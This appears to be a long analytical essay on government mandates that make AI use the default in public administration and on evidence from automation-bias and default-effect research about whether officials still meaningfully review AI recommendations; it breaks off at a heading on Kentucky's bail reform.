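# Default-on AI mandates and the erosion of meaningful human review in public administration

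## What is a default-on AI mandate, and what counts as meaningful human review?

A default-on AI mandate is an institutional rule or target that makes using artificial intelligence the normal way to do administrative work, so that an agency or official needs a reason or has to make an effort not to use it. The British government adopted a mild, conditional version in March 2025. An industry association proposed one for the Australian state of Victoria that August, and the United Arab Emirates announced a far-reaching one in April 2026.

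Public bodies that adopt AI often also promise that a person will keep checking what matters. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, a page that follows that Australian department's published AI statement, records its promise not to use AI to make decisions affecting people or organisations without human oversight. Australia's social services department goes further and commits to having a person check every AI output before anyone acts on it, according to the machine-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*.

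The commitments to use AI by default and to keep a person in charge can conflict. Suppose an official in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support. Before she has read any of it, a system displays a recommendation to refuse the claim at the top of her screen. She can accept the recommendation with one click. To do anything else, she has to open a second screen, pick a reason code and write a paragraph that her supervisor will see. Nobody has ordered her to accept, and she has full power to allow the claim, but her office's rules make acceptance the normal course. It is unclear whether a claimant still gets a human review under these rules, or whether the official is only signing off on the system's recommendation.

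### How rules can favour the machine's answer

An institution can make acceptance of AI normal in several ways, which leave officials different amounts of discretion. The mildest is an *adoption default*, a rule that a task or project uses AI unless someone justifies an alternative. For example, a city planning department might require an AI tool in every new project and ask managers who don't want one to write a memo explaining why. Such a rule does not dictate decisions in individual cases. An official who gets an AI summary of a neighbour's objection to a building permit can still read the objection and decide for herself.

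Under a *decision default*, the system's output in each individual case stands unless an official acts to change it. For example, software at a tax office might set late-filing penalties on Monday, with the letters going out on Friday unless an inspector has stopped them. If every inspector is off sick that week, the penalties still stand.

Under a *one-sided duty to explain*, officials must give reasons for rejecting a system's recommendation but not for accepting it. A visa officer who agrees with the software clicks once, while a colleague who disagrees has to write a justification. The UK Home Office has run an immigration tool that works this way. Recording the reasons for disagreement is good practice, but an official who wrongly accepts a recommendation to refuse a visa leaves no reasons for anyone to examine.

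Some systems allow no override. Suppose that software calculates a pension from a tax record, and the clerk at the counter can see that the record belongs to somebody else but has no field for correcting it. The clerk can only apologise and recommend an appeal. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a classification of the roles people play around AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) give the example of a car's emergency brakes, which act too fast for the driver to correct them, although someone may still be able to adjust their sensitivity beforehand.

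An official who cannot override the software is not reviewing its decisions. Decision defaults and one-sided duties to explain are harder to judge because they leave the official formally free to decide differently. A department that uses either can truthfully report that its staff had the power to change every outcome, even if they never did.

### The conditions of a real review

*Meaningful human review* means that a person with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome examines the case, and changes the outcome when it is wrong. This definition is deliberately demanding because each part can fail while the others hold. *Rubber-stamping* means formally approving an output without examining the case.

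Authority is the easiest part of meaningful review to set out in writing, and in British central government it has a settled legal basis. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), a lecture by the country's most senior civil servant, cites the Carltona principle, which comes from a 1943 Court of Appeal case and draws no distinction between the decisions of officials and those of ministers. An official who reviews a machine's output in a minister's name can therefore, in principle, exercise the minister's power over it, though her line manager may not expect her to.

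Competence covers knowing the rules, the kinds of case that come up, and something of how the system tends to go wrong. Baum and Laux also distinguish people who could reach the same judgement independently from people whose judgement the system has partly formed. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning belongs to the first group. Their example of the second is an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its model of risk has reshaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can overrule an alert, but does so using ideas absorbed from the system. Something similar could happen to new office staff who have never decided a claim without a recommendation on the screen. Even with good training and experience, they would be a poor independent check.

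Meaningful review requires information from the case file itself, beyond the AI system's summary. If a tool summarizes a forty-page file in half a page and recommends refusal, a reviewer who reads only the summary can check whether the recommendation fits it, but cannot discover that the summary leaves out a doctor's letter.

An official who has to clear 300 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, with no breaks. That may be ample for a change of address, but even an able official cannot meaningfully review a disputed disability claim in that time.

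Baum and Laux hold that human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has capacity, information and authority. They do not list willingness, which should be a separate condition and which an organisation chart does not show. A reviewer can have the authority, skill, information and time to disagree with the system and still prefer not to, perhaps because the office counts exceptions or because the last colleague who made many of them had to explain herself at a meeting.

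A good reviewer can meet the final part of the definition, the effect on the outcome, without changing many outcomes. If the system is right every time, even a perfect reviewer changes nothing. Baum and Laux discuss the person who watches a process and deliberately leaves it alone. They argue that when the process does not need that person's approval, the watching makes no causal difference to the particular output but still serves a purpose, because the watcher would have stopped a defective one. However, nobody can observe what a reviewer would have done. If two officials each approve a thousand recommendations in a month and change none, their records look the same even if one has read every file and found no mistakes while the other has read nothing. To tell them apart, somebody has to know independently which recommendations were wrong, and nobody has that information for most administrative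 decisions.

### Deciding and correcting

Baum and Laux distinguish two quite different positions a reviewer can hold. In the first, a person is a necessary step in the process, so no decision comes out without her. They compare this role to a gate and think it is what the familiar phrase "human in the loop" should mean. In the second, the process runs by itself, and a person outside it can stop it or change its result. They compare this role to a switch and reserve the phrase "human on the loop" for it.

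The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a chance to veto is easy to miss because the two can look nearly identical on a screen. An influential scale of automation, which Baum and Laux discuss, puts them on neighbouring levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out automatically. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the person has, although the scale treats it as one more increment of machine authority.

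An approval gate and a veto window differ in what happens when the official does nothing. At an approval gate, the claim waits, while in a veto window the output takes effect, so a veto window is a decision default. When an office has too few staff, an approval gate produces a queue, which claimants and newspapers notice, but a veto window produces none because unread decisions still go out on time.

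Baum and Laux argue that a gate is not necessarily the safer design, and that a law or policy requiring human approval does not by itself solve the problem. A person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, provides no oversight. Someone outside the process who is prepared for the task and able to intervene may protect people better. European law contains traces of both ideas, since the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions taken solely by automated means and the AI Act demands effective oversight. Baum and Laux's argument seems right, and it applies to the benefits official with the one-click screen. Strictly speaking she is a gate, since no refusal goes out without her. But the content of the decision is already there when she arrives, and agreeing takes much less effort than disagreeing, so the arrangement works as a decision default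 even though she makes the final click.

The correcting role is also difficult. Baum and Laux take up an old observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation changes the human's task rather than removing it, and often makes the remaining work harder while giving the human less practice. For example, an official who monitors four thousand claims a week has to spot the unusual ones without the familiarity that came from deciding forty a week.

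The timing of human involvement also matters. A reviewer who checks an output before it takes effect can stop a wrong decision from affecting the claimant. An auditor who reads a sample of last week's refusals can have the system adjusted for future claimants, but the people already refused go without the money unless someone reopens their cases. People can also set limits in advance on what a system may do. A department might, for example, let software grant a licence but never refuse one. A promise of "human oversight" could refer to any of these, but only review before the output takes effect matches what most people would expect from "a person will check your case".

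In many offices, one official is expected both to approve each case and to notice if the system as a whole is going wrong. Combining these roles is possible in principle, but Baum and Laux warn that it creates role conflicts and a risk of *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated output more than the evidence warrants. An official who spends the day processing cases is poorly placed to ask whether the process should be running.

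### What the mandates require

The Australian proposal is weaker than its press coverage suggested. In *AI First* (2025), the Australian Information Industry Association, the technology industry's lobby group, asks Victoria to adopt "default consideration", which would require agencies to consider AI actively when they plan projects and buy systems. An agency that considered AI and rejected it would still comply. In an Australian Financial Review story, *AI Use Recommended as Default for Victorian Public Service*, Ilanbey (2025) described a stronger requirement, under which public servants would have to use AI as a first choice in their work and justify themselves if they did not. That version would be a full adoption default, and it would apply to individual staff rather than project planners.

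The gap arises partly because the association wants Victoria to copy the "cloud first" policies that moved government computing onto rented servers. By the association's account, the American version told agencies to prefer the cloud unless an alternative was shown to offer better value or security, so anyone following that precedent will expect agencies to have to justify not using AI. The precedent is also weaker than the association suggests, because moving a benefits database to another company's servers does not change who decides each claim, whereas an AI tool may supply the decision. The association does propose starting with low-risk pilots, such as summarising documents and triaging service requests, and denies that it aims to replace people.

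It is unclear whether Victoria adopted the principle. At least one agency has gone ahead on its own. iTnews reported in *State Revenue Office Vic expands AI use in its contact centre* that the office is using AI more widely there. The state also plans to abolish the department that oversees digital matters and split up its responsibilities, according to iTnews' *Vic to abolish gov department with digital oversight*.

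Out-Law's *AI ‘mantra’ to drive UK government ‘digitalisation’* (2025) reports Britain's principle that nobody should spend "substantive time" on a task that digital tools or AI can do better and faster, so long as the work is "to the same high quality and standard". Read literally, that condition excludes a tool that is quick but less accurate than an official. Much then depends on who makes the comparison and whether the department knows how accurate its officials were before the tool was introduced.

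Keir Starmer's government announced that principle, and it is unclear whether it formally survives under Andy Burnham, who replaced him as prime minister in July 2026. Burnham spread responsibility for technology policy across government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He also abolished the technology department, and *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that parts of it had still not been reassigned.

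The UK government is pushing civil servants to adopt AI. In September 2026 official guidance told them to use AI only when necessary, and to consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine would do instead, which came close to making non-use the default. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had the guidance changed within days, arguing that encouraging adoption mattered too. Under the new text, staff are responsible for their work and must check AI output for inaccuracy, bias and unfairness. In November Hill (2026) noted in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that the Cabinet Secretary's published objectives now included leading AI adoption in the civil service.

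The Emirati plan goes much further. It concerns agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives a target of using it in 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years. Its stated aims include "autonomous execution and decision-making". During those two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in implementing the new standards, and their understanding and mastery of the technology. These criteria don't include the accuracy of decisions on individual cases, though the announcement promises a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact.

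A follow-up, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, puts each minister or head of entity in charge of a team that sets targets and indicators, approves a first package of services, and provides training for 80,000 employees. Neither announcement contains a rule on human review or explains how to count to 50%. The counting method matters because a ministry could reach half by automating certificate renewals or by automating refusals of residence permits, which are quite different uses.

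### The case for the mandates

One serious argument for these rules is that they could reduce delay. The Social Market Foundation's *In the blink of an AI* (2024) estimates that people in Britain spent the equivalent of more than 6,895 working years on the phone to the benefits and tax departments in 2022–23. Based on case studies in similar sectors, the think tank believes automation could handle two thirds of those calls. Defenders of human review sometimes forget that waiting weeks for a decision harms a claimant even when the decision is correct.

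Starmer also cited cost, speaking of £45 billion in savings, though from digital reform as a whole and not from AI alone. Civil Service World's *'We don't want a bigger state'* reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the examples of driver licensing officials opening 45,000 envelopes a day and tax staff answering 100,000 phone calls. Few people would argue that opening envelopes requires human judgement.

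A written statement to the UK Parliament (2025) describes a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations, from September to December 2024. *Peter Kyle's speech at CityWeek 2025* (Kyle, 2025) puts the staff time saved at 26 minutes a day but gives the number of participants as 40,000. The trial concerned an office assistant, so its result does not carry over to software that recommends decisions on claims.

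Consistency is the least developed part of the supporters' case for the mandates. The Australian association uses the word for planning, investment and skills across agencies, not for treating similar claims alike. The Social Market Foundation does say that automation abroad has reduced mistakes in allocating benefits. Still, there is a good argument that two claimants with the same facts should not get different answers because different officials handled their claims. But software that treats similar cases alike will also repeat a mistake in every one of them, which makes a competent reviewer more valuable.

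Time spent reviewing AI output reduces the time AI saves, so a department cannot keep the whole saving and also review every case in full. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) estimates that British central government handles about 143 million complex, repetitive transactions a year, and that saving one minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work. If an official then spent a minute checking each one, nothing would be saved. Larger savings per transaction would leave time for some checking, and a department could check only the difficult cases.

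### From using the tool to following it

None of this shows that a default-on mandate damages review. An adoption default ensures that a system will produce an output, but it doesn't determine how much weight the official gives that output. A department could have a strict adoption default and no decision default if it required AI in every case but also required officials to record their own conclusion before seeing the recommendation.

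There is reason to suspect that a default-on mandate will weaken human review. Kyle thought it "almost certain" that civil service numbers would fall as services went digital, and if a department cuts posts in line with the savings it expects, officials will lose the time for review without anyone having decided to abolish it. A minister assessed on speed has little reason to welcome officials who slow things down. Staff who must justify not using AI on a project may also come to expect that they must justify not following its output in an individual case.

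These mechanisms are plausible, but plausibility is weak evidence. Officials may equally resent a tool their superiors have forced on them and ignore it. To show that an adoption default becomes a decision default, researchers would need to find officials accepting wrong outputs that they would have corrected if using AI were optional. A rise in the share of accepted recommendations would not be enough, since the system might have improved. The first step is to examine how people treat a machine's advice when no mandate pressures them to follow it.

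## Do people check a machine's advice less than they should?

People can check a machine's advice too little, but they can also ignore advice they should take. In a flight simulator, students with an automated aid missed problems that students without one almost always caught. But recruiters and bankers turned down recommendations that would have earned them money.

An official can follow a machine's wrong advice without showing automation bias. If the system is right 95 times in 100 and checking it takes an hour, relying on it may be sensible even though it will sometimes lead to mistakes. To show bias, researchers have to give people easy access to better evidence than the machine's advice and see whether they use it.

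### Missed problems and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. According to the abstract, people without the computer outperformed people with it. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment, and they are less one-sided.

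Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

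Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to flag six of them, so its users could make an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Users missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without the aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and following it was a *commission error*. Users followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

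The aid was right on the other 88 events, and there its users gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students. They gave about six fewer where it failed, so over all 100 events they responded correctly to 88.67, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. An agency that counts total errors would therefore want the aid. But a reviewer's job is to catch the cases the system gets wrong, and the aid made people worse at those.

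Too much faith in the machine doesn't explain this. The aid announced 94% of events, but its users guessed about 81%, so they relied on an aid they believed was wrong nearly one time in five. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, and because Skitka asked them after the flights, some may have given that answer to explain their own mistakes.

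Adding a second person did not help either. In a follow-up with 144 students, those who flew in pairs made about as many errors of each kind as those who flew alone. This is discouraging for any office that hopes a second signatory will catch what the first one missed. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, but a second signatory in a busy office usually has other work too. Training students about the two types of error reduced commission errors, but an on-screen reminder to verify had no effect.

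### Where the attention goes

The multiplication problems matter because having other tasks to do seems to be a large part of the explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed two mostly separate bodies of research, one on complacency, which means watching an automated system too little, and the other on automation bias. They proposed that both come from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one.

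An official who answers the phone, writes letters and approves claims that software has already assessed may give her attention to the phone and the letters, because those tasks need her while the software seems to be handling the claims. If the software then doesn't detect that a claimant's income has been entered twice, she won't catch the mistake either, because she isn't checking the income. This is an omission error.

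A commission error can happen in two ways, which Skitka tried to separate in later experiments. The official may act on the recommendation without opening the file, or she may open it, see the payslip that contradicts the recommendation, and give the payslip too little weight. Extra time per case should help an official who never opens the file, but may do little for one who reads it and defers anyway.

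On this account, even a conscientious official will make these errors when they have too much to do. Laboratory studies that give participants only one task may therefore understate the problem.

### Machine advice against human advice

Much administrative evidence, unlike a gauge reading, is open to argument. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) examines the question in public administration. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

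Neither the first study nor the second found evidence of automation bias. Participants deferred to the algorithm no more than they did to the expert.

This finding is narrow and doesn't contradict the simulator results. The simulator experiment compared students who had an aid with students who had none, so it measured the effect of having advice at all. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave everyone advice and varied whether it came from a machine or an expert. If people defer too much to any confident recommendation, that comparison will show no difference even though both groups are checking too little. The result is evidence against the idea that officials defer more to advice when it comes from a computer.

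The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. This is *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches what one already believes.

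Selective adherence is harder to detect than plain over-reliance. Suppose an official rejects a fifth of all recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections favour applicants she finds sympathetic. From the total number of rejections, her manager would think she was exercising her own judgment and would not see that wrong recommendations against everyone else were going through unexamined.

It is less clear how far this applies to working civil servants. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal with the public directly, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. That may be reasonable, because an experienced official's judgement is evidence about the case. It becomes a fault when the judgement is a stereotype, though officials who have been warned about discrimination in training or by the press may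 be on guard against this.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

For a much larger test, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional picked one applicant from each of twelve pairs to hire or to lend to. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the test in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

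The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals chose unaided. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

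Even when the AI's overall grade clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much better than chance. Participants with the AI earned no more than those without it, though most would have earned more by following the AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, meaning relying on an automated output less than its accuracy warrants.

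The professionals took little notice of the AI and so lost most of the accuracy it offered, but some of its discrimination still affected their choices. Professionals working without AI had tended to favour women. With the generic AI, choices tilted against women and against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

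The study also concludes that participants followed the generic AI more when its preferences matched their own, which would be selective adherence. The evidence for this looks weak. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the advice doesn't seem to have strengthened the influence of their prejudices.

The experiment also put less pressure on recruiters than an office would. They earned about six euros on average, and no boss had asked them to use the system. In follow-up interviews with thirteen volunteers, the professionals described themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. The employer in this experiment had no view on the AI, but if a real employer had announced that using AI was now normal, that loyalty might have pushed them towards the AI's recommendations.

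### When disagreeing takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) made rejecting advice more work than accepting it, which neither of the experiments above did. They asked 2,784 American crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told them that an AI had produced each figure, but had in fact written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes a language model had made on similar tables.

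Half the participants could mark a figure as wrong without correcting it, while the other half also had to type in the right one. As expected, people who had to supply a correction challenged fewer figures and let more wrong ones through, but they also challenged fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

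The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes effort. That is accurate, but it leaves out that people also made fewer false corrections. Both effects matter to a department thinking of making officials justify every rejection, because the extra work discourages bad objections as well as good ones.

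Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the extra typing. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so the result is not enough reason for agencies to staff their review teams with them.

A made-up example shows how much the share of wrong suggestions matters. A sceptical reviewer catches 70% of wrong suggestions but also wrongly changes 10% of the right ones. A more trusting colleague catches 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. If four in every seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic gets 79% of cases right and the colleague 59%. In an office where the software is wrong on 50 claims in 1,000, the sceptic ends up with 110 wrong decisions, because she misses 15 errors and creates 95 new ones.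 Her colleague ends up with 54, compared with 50 for the software alone.

An agency might still prefer the sceptic, for instance if she catches wrongful refusals and introduces small overpayments. But it should know that it is accepting some errors to avoid others. Whether people check "less than they should" depends on how often the system is wrong and which mistakes do the most harm.

The kind of error mattered too. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they had to apply the reporting rules to spot. A benefits official knows the rules far better than a crowdworker, so her rate should be higher. The pattern is still worrying because a misapplied eligibility rule will usually harm a claimant more than a typing mistake and is harder to see.

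### What tips people one way or the other

The research does not support a general rule that people trust machines too much, or too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) identifies the type of task and the level of automation as signs of which bias will dominate. The experiments above fit that reasonably well. Watching gauges is tedious work that a machine mostly does, and people leave it to the machine. Professionals believe they judge job applicants well, and several whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed doubted that an AI could rate an interview at all. Many benefits jobs involve both kinds of work. The same official might overlook a change of address that the software failed to flag and then reject its assessment of whether a couple live together.

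*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier studies suggesting that time pressure and complexity make people more likely to over-rely on a machine's advice. These are the conditions most like those in an understaffed office.

Beck and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) showing that people, by contrast, turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. The strength and duration of this effect are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues found that making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. Officials may also never see the mistakes. If a wrongly refused claimant gives up, the official is left thinking the refusal was sound.

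Accountability is the condition that agencies can most easily change, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. Some experiments have found that making people answer for their decisions reduces automation bias. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

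When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. An official who writes "I checked the file and agree with the recommendation" as her justification could likewise be sincere but wrong about what she checked.

Being watched can also make people reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested whether people avoid using AI because of how it makes them look. Participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. Those made more concerned about their image followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. The answers they substituted for the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time. In an office where colleagues admire independent judgement, officials may override sound advice to show their own, but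 if managers treat each override as a nuisance, the same wish to look competent would encourage officials to agree with the AI.

### From the laboratory to the office

It is hard to say whether these experiments overstate or understate how little officials check a machine's advice. The simulator flights took a little over an hour in all, the crowdworkers spent roughly nine minutes on their ten tables, and the recruiters and bankers made twelve choices. No participant had a backlog, a supervisor or years of using the same software behind them. The researchers also planted errors far more densely than a working system would produce them, because otherwise they would have had too little to measure. An official whose software is wrong once a week has much less to keep her alert. But she also has training, legal duties and a real person affected by her decision, none of which the students in the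 flight simulator had.

Most of the experiments above used a grade, an alarm or a single figure, which a person can compare with the evidence. A language model can also summarise the evidence and draft the reasons for the decision. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has been accumulating. In one experiment they describe, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards its opinions, both in the text and in their own beliefs afterwards. An official who asks a model to draft a refusal letter may similarly come to agree with the refusal while editing the letter. The experiment did not involve officials deciding cases, so this is a guess, though I don't think it is far-fetched.

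The largest gap in these experiments is that nobody worked under a rule that made AI the default, or had to explain to a manager why they disregarded it. The closest experiments compare people who always have an aid with people who never do. None compares advice that appears in every case with advice that people can request, which is the comparison most relevant to a default-on mandate.

Such an experiment would not be difficult to design. An agency could randomly assign officials to see a recommendation on every claim or only when they ask for one, give both groups the same claims with some of the same wrong recommendations, and count the wrong decisions. The count would have to cover all the claims, including those on which nobody asked for advice. Officials would probably ask mainly about difficult claims, so counting only those claims would make advice on request look worse than it is.

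## Does making an answer the default change what officials decide?

People choose an option more often when it is preset. Much of the research on this *default effect* concerns choices people make for themselves, such as which product to buy or whether to become an organ donor. The best evidence on officials comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law recommended that judges release most defendants without requiring money bail. Judges became more lenient, but the typical judge still rejected the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

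### Why people keep a preset option

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons why people might keep a preset option: changing it takes effort, they may read it as a recommendation, or they may treat it as the status quo and judge everything else against it. These reasons lead to different predictions about what a benefits official will do with a housing claim that has "refuse" already filled in.

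If the official accepts default refusals to save effort, she will accept more of them with each extra screen she has to open to reject one, and more still at the end of a busy week. The effect should disappear once accepting and rejecting take the same number of clicks. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures partly fit this explanation, since they challenged fewer figures when they had to type in a correction.

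If an official reads the preset answer as a recommendation, making it equally easy to accept or reject won't help much. Its influence then depends on her opinion of whoever chose it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them. An official who thinks her department bought the software to cut spending may discount its refusals. One whose minister has just announced that AI is the normal way of working may treat them almost as instructions. This is the most direct way a policy of using AI by default could lead officials to accept its answers by default.

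If a preset refusal becomes an official's reference point, she will ask whether the file contains enough to overturn it, rather than whether the claimant is entitled to support. That is a harder test for the claimant to pass, although the law hasn't changed. Recording her own conclusion before she sees the system's answer should help in this case. The usual version of the reference-point theory, that people dislike losing something they already have, fits officials less well because the money at stake isn't theirs.

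All of these explanations were developed for people choosing for themselves, but an official chooses for somebody else and may have to answer for the result, a difference that matters in Kentucky.

### How strong the effect is

Organ donation is the standard example of how defaults affect decisions. In some European countries people count as donors unless they object, and in others only if they sign up. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) found that between 86% and almost 100% of people counted as willing donors in the opt-out countries, compared with 4% to 28% in the opt-in countries.

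Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed to be organ donors, and when they had to opt out, 82% did. Switching took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap. A third group had no preset answer, and 79% of them agreed. Compared with that group, presetting "donor" raised agreement only slightly, while presetting "not a donor" cut it by nearly half. The effect of a preset answer depends on what people would have chosen without it.

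The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules. Families can still object, and doctors may hesitate. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020), a later review, also found more donations and transplants under opt-out rules, but described the default as one factor among many.

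Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. On average, presetting an option raised its uptake by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. These figures measure the difference between two opposite presets, so an agency that moves from a blank form to a preset answer would probably see a smaller effect.

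The results also varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one default experiment run on 11 groups of participants, with effects ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9. It also describes a default that backfired. Patients given a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than those who had to book their own.

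To find out why some defaults work better than others, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design suggested that the default was recommended, was the status quo or saved effort. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, while saving effort made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence, because the coders were guessing what participants had thought, and the status quo result became less certain under a stricter test.

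The studies also hardly varied the effort needed to switch, which governments can vary a great deal. Chile at one point replaced a tick box for refusing to be an organ donor with a notarised statement. An official who has to write a paragraph for her supervisor faces a level of effort between those two, so the studies don't rule out that effort matters in offices.

### The dispute over publication bias

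These averages may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Researchers have argued about this problem in studies of *nudges*, a wider group of techniques, including defaults, that change how people see a choice without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of *d* = 0.43, but also a moderate bias towards positive results.

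Two groups of critics replied in the same journal that this average was much too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, called the publication bias severe and got an average of 0.04 after combining several statistical models of it. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

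The evidence for defaults is stronger than the title of Maier and colleagues' paper suggests. The correction reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12 for the category of nudges that includes defaults, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for that category was inconclusive rather than negative. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism.

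That exception rests on the work of Jachimowicz and colleagues, who had checked for publication bias. One of their checks estimates which results are missing from the literature and adds them back in. When Szaszi, Higney and colleagues used the same method on nudges in general, the average effect fell to 0.08. For defaults, the average rose to 0.80 because the missing studies seemed to have large effects. This is encouraging, but Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about their bias tests because the studies differ so much.

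Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025) reports that a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, with about 30 million participants, also found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. But Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that these near-zero averages depend on the correction models' assumption that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero means that about half of all nudges backfire. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the models imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. It is also possible that few nudges backfire, most do very little and some work well, and the published data can't show which explanation is right.

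Replication Index calculates that nudges with positive effects still have an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44, depending on the model. This supports nudging less than it seems to, since an average that leaves out the negative effects will always be positive. More importantly, effects differ so much that a department cannot use any single average to predict what a preset refusal will do in its own offices. Studies of officials are more useful for that.

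### Kentucky's bail reform

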